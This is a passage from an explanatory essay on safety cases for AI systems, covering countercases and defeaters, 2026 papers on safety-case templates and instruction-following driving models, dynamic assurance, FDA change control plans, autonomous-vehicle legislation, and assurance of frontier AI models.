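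Bloomfield and Rushby's main remedy is to make the search for defeaters a recorded part of the work, like the search for hazards. A separate team can also write a *countercase*, which argues that the system is unsafe. A countercase needs only one strong defeater, so the robotaxi's critics could concentrate on the low sun. But a team that works entirely apart may raise irrelevant objections because it does not know the original argument.

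These remedies would have addressed part of the Nimrod problem. Under Assurance 2.0, a case is unfinished until the engineers have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a remaining risk, so nobody could have treated a case with many open hazards still in it as complete. But people who already believe an aircraft is safe may accept remaining risks too easily. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which the inquiry criticised for failing to do its job properly. Reviewers need time to examine a case and authority to reject it.

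There is little evidence yet of how well the remedies work. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby reported some success in training engineers and managers, and planned further evaluation. Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be shorter and easier to understand, but recording every defeater makes them longer. Software can hide resolved defeaters until a reader asks for them, and an evaluator can summarise the case for its users, but someone still has to read all of it.

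### Two applications from 2026

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers developers a vocabulary and reusable templates. It distinguishes five types of argument, including demonstrative, comparative and normative ones, and seven families of evidence, from formal methods to field data. In the robotaxi case, the filter proof fits a demonstrative argument, the crash rate a comparative one and the regulator's decision a normative one. The categories can overlap, and they mainly help two companies compare their safety cases without using the same word for different things.

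The templates lead to four patterns for situations that older safety cases rarely faced. Developers may discover what a model can do only after training it, have no correct answers to test it against, need to update it repeatedly, or have to decide whether a risk is below a set threshold. The worked example, a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, illustrates the lack of correct answers. Developers in that position often argue that the system is no worse than the existing process, but that process may never have been certified either.

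*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) deals with a newer danger in cars that follow instructions, which is that a passenger might tell the car to reverse while a pedestrian is behind it. The paper examines SimLingo, which drives in a simulator using a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into driving commands.

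Yu and colleagues first extended the hazard analysis used for cars. For nine situations, such as overtaking, changing lanes and reversing, they worked out what a dangerous instruction could cause and what should happen after a safe one. From this they built two argument patterns, one to show that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other to show that it accepts safe ones. The second is needed because a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first. The two patterns share the same situations because an instruction to turn left may be safe at one moment and dangerous the next.

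The resulting safety case claims that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use only in the simulator, where other road users move at random and the car relies on a camera, so it gives no assurance about real streets. The patterns do not yet cover ambiguous instructions or ones designed to trick the model. Analysts following the published procedure search the system's documents for evidence supporting each lowest-level goal, but have no separate step for seeking evidence against it. Yu and colleagues invite analysts to correct weaknesses in the patterns, but a countercase, which would set out the evidence against the goals, would be a useful addition.

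### When the system changes

A safety case describes one version of a system in one set of conditions. If the robotaxi company retrains its network, the perception bound and the road statistics may no longer apply, although the filter proof still applies. In the modular safety cases Adler and Klaes describe, each component comes with guarantees and with demands on other components. The network might guarantee an error of at most 5 metres in daylight, which is what the filter demands. After an update, engineers check whether the guarantee still holds and which other arguments rely on it. The company also has to watch for changes outside its control. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's language model, which may change without notice.

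*Dynamic assurance* keeps checking the argument's assumptions against live data. The robotaxi could measure how quickly its brakes slow it, compare the camera's distance estimates with a laser's, and record how high the sun is. If a measurement contradicts an assumption, the software marks the claims that depend on that assumption, and the car slows down or stops taking passengers until somebody resolves the problem. Sensors can't check a few of the assumptions, such as how a court would judge the car's driving, so people have to review those.

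Few developers seem to have completed this loop. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of how developers apply principles such as safety and fairness in working AI systems. They found many tools that detect changes in the data, keep records or block an update that fails a test. But the studies rarely connected these tools into one system in which a warning leads to a decision by a responsible person and to new evidence. Many studies described designs or prototypes without testing them in realistic use. The two reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies to include, so the exact selection is debatable, but the lack of realistic trials is a broad pattern.

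American law already lets makers of medical AI obtain approval for some changes in advance. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit statutory power to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. If a company sold a system like the AI Clinician, its plan might allow retraining on new hospital records whenever the new version matched the old one on an independent set of patients. Extending the advice to patients outside intensive care would probably need a new application.

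The FDA in effect approves a procedure for making safe changes before anyone has seen their results. This works well if the tests in the plan can detect a harmful change. Even the original sepsis system is hard to evaluate from past records, so a retrained version could pass every planned test and still give worse advice.

### Legal demands for safety cases

The main proposal for cars in the United States is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would require manufacturers to produce safety cases for their driving systems. A House subcommittee advanced it in February by 12 to 11, on party lines. The National Law Review reported in the spring that the bill was still before the full committee and would neither create new liability rules nor protect manufacturers who complied with it.

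According to *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, from the bill tracker PolicyRisk, a manufacturer would need a safety case for every version of its system before selling that version. If each software update counted as a new version, a company that updates every four weeks would need 13 safety cases a year. It could manage this only with a modular case in which most of the argument stayed the same between versions.

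A separate bill covers driverless lorries. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) describes a committee vote of 62 to 2 in May, although its headline implies a vote by the whole House. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring a safety case to show that the lorry is at least as safe as one with a human driver. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* adds that the case must include a hazard analysis and cover abilities such as recognising school buses. Manufacturers would certify their own compliance.

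The department's national strategy, published in September, does not fill the gap. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the strategy creates no binding duties and that a first notice about performance standards was still pending in early November.

UN Regulation 185 goes further in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer seeking approval must present a safety case, which the authorities assess together with the company's safety management and test results. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles in service and report problems. An outside assessor protects against confirmation bias better than self-certification does, provided the assessor understands neural networks well enough to find a defeater that the manufacturer missed.

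Liability law may discourage companies from recording their doubts. If the robotaxi company records low sun as a remaining risk and accepts it, an injured pedestrian's lawyer could use that record to show that the company knew about the risk. Without the record, the accident might look like bad luck. Regulators can reduce this incentive by treating a failure to search for obvious defeaters as a fault in itself.

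### Carrying the method over to frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which companies adapt to many uses. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby compare the assurance of these models with eight steps that aircraft engineers follow, from describing the system's environment to assembling the safety case.

The developer of a general model can hardly begin, because it does not know where others will use the model. Even when the developer knows the use, it cannot specify and verify a learned component in the usual way. Bloomfield and Rushby found that company and government safety frameworks relied on weak methods such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The frameworks' remedy was to adjust the model itself, and none mentioned a separate, well-verified guard. Only the "guaranteed safe AI" proposal came closer,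 and it explicitly covers three of the eight steps. It leaves out hazard analysis, the validation of requirements and the overall safety case, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider the most difficult and failure-prone.

They recommend that developers take representative uses, such as advice to patients, through all eight steps. They also object to considering only catastrophes, because small harms add up. If one conversation in a million leads to an injury, a model that has a billion conversations a week will lead to 1,000 injuries a week.

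This advice suits a model in a defined product better than one that anybody can use for anything. Developers of the second kind sometimes argue that their model cannot do serious harm, and cite tests in which it failed at dangerous tasks. Such tests may not reliably distinguish an incapable model from a capable one that failed because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. Users may later find a better way to get the model to do the task.

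Bloomfield and Rushby regard arguments from design as stronger than arguments from probability. For example, a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. That argument is more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. Similarly, a language model with no connection to a power station's controls is safer in that respect than a connected one that has never misused its access in tests. Leaving out the connection also means losing any benefit it would have brought.

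A safety case should also be stronger if the decision it supports is irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own computers can release it to a few users, watch for harm and withdraw it. Once strangers have downloaded a model's weights, the company cannot recall them, so it needs much stronger evidence before publishing them.
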